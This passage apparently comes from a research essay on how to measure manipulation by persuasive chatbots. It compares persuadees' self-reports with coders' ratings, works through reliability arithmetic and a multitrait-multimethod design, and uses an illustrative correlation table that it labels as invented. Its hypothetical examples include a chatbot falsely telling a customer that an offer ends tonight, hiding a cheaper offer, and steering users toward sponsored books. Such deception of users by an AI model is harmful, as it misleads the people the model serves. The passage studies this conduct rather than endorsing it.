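| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Yes | No | Policy support | Claims |
| Salvi and colleagues | No, but asked about bias | Yes | Choice of book | Whether people identified the sponsored books |

None of these studies reports how closely persuadees and coders agreed about the same conversations. Shen and colleagues came closest. They asked participants how manipulative the chatbot was, defining manipulation as pushing them towards a hidden incentive, and ran the detectors on the same transcripts, but their paper doesn't report the participants' answers. Researchers could also use the DeepMind data to check whether people whose chatbot used more tactics rated it as less balanced.

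### What low agreement would mean

Suppose a researcher does make this comparison and finds a low correlation. One possible reason is that the measures contain a lot of random error, which makes any correlation between them smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the persuadees' single question had a reliability of 0.5 and the coders' ratings had a reliability of 0.15, the expected correlation between them would be only √(0.5 × 0.15), or 0.27, even if both measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then be close to the maximum expected. If better training raised the coders' reliability to 0.8, the maximum expected correlation would rise to 0.63, and the same 0.25 would reflect a real difference in how persuadees and coders saw the conversations.

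Self-reports, coders' ratings and measured effects might also disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that an offer ends tonight. The customer had already decided to buy, but finds this pushy and may call it manipulation. A coder who knows the claim is false records a manipulative tactic, though it had no effect on the purchase. If the chatbot had instead left out a cheaper offer, a coder without a price list might record no tactic and the customer might be delighted, even though the effect on the purchase could be large.

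### Separating error from different questions

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design as a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, and compare all the correlations.

For a chatbot study, persuadees and coders could both answer three questions. Did the chatbot use unfair tactics? How far did it change the persuadee's mind? How pressured did the persuadee feel? The correlations between their answers might look like this, with invented numbers:

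| | Coders on tactics | Coders on effect | Coders on pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadees on tactics | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Persuadees on effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Persuadees on pressure | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Here persuadees and coders agree fairly well about tactics (0.50) and about pressure (0.45). A researcher who had compared only persuadees' sense of pressure with coders' ratings of tactics would have found agreement of 0.25, and might have concluded that the persuadees were inaccurate when the two groups had answered different questions.

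Researchers should also check how strongly each group's answers correlate with each other. If persuadees' answers about tactics and pressure correlated at 0.7, higher than the 0.50 and 0.45 in the table, a general liking or dislike of the chatbot would probably be influencing both. This may have happened with the health chatbots in the DeepMind trials.

The correlation of 0.10 for effect means that persuadees, coders or both are bad at judging how much the chatbot changed someone's mind. A high correlation wouldn't have shown that their judgments were right, because both could be relying on the same assumptions about what persuades people, as participants and observers seem to have done in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. Measuring effects requires a third method, random assignment, which works only for groups. Researchers could test 20 versions of a chatbot against a control group, then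 see whether persuadees or coders ranked the versions more accurately, judged by the measured effects.

Even 20 versions of the chatbot would give only a rough answer. If persuadees' average estimates correlated at 0.6 with the measured effects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Shen and colleagues plan to release their data, and coders could then rate the same conversations for manipulation using the question the persuadees answered. But the data cover only six versions, too few to show much about whether persuadees or coders are better at judging the chatbot's effects.
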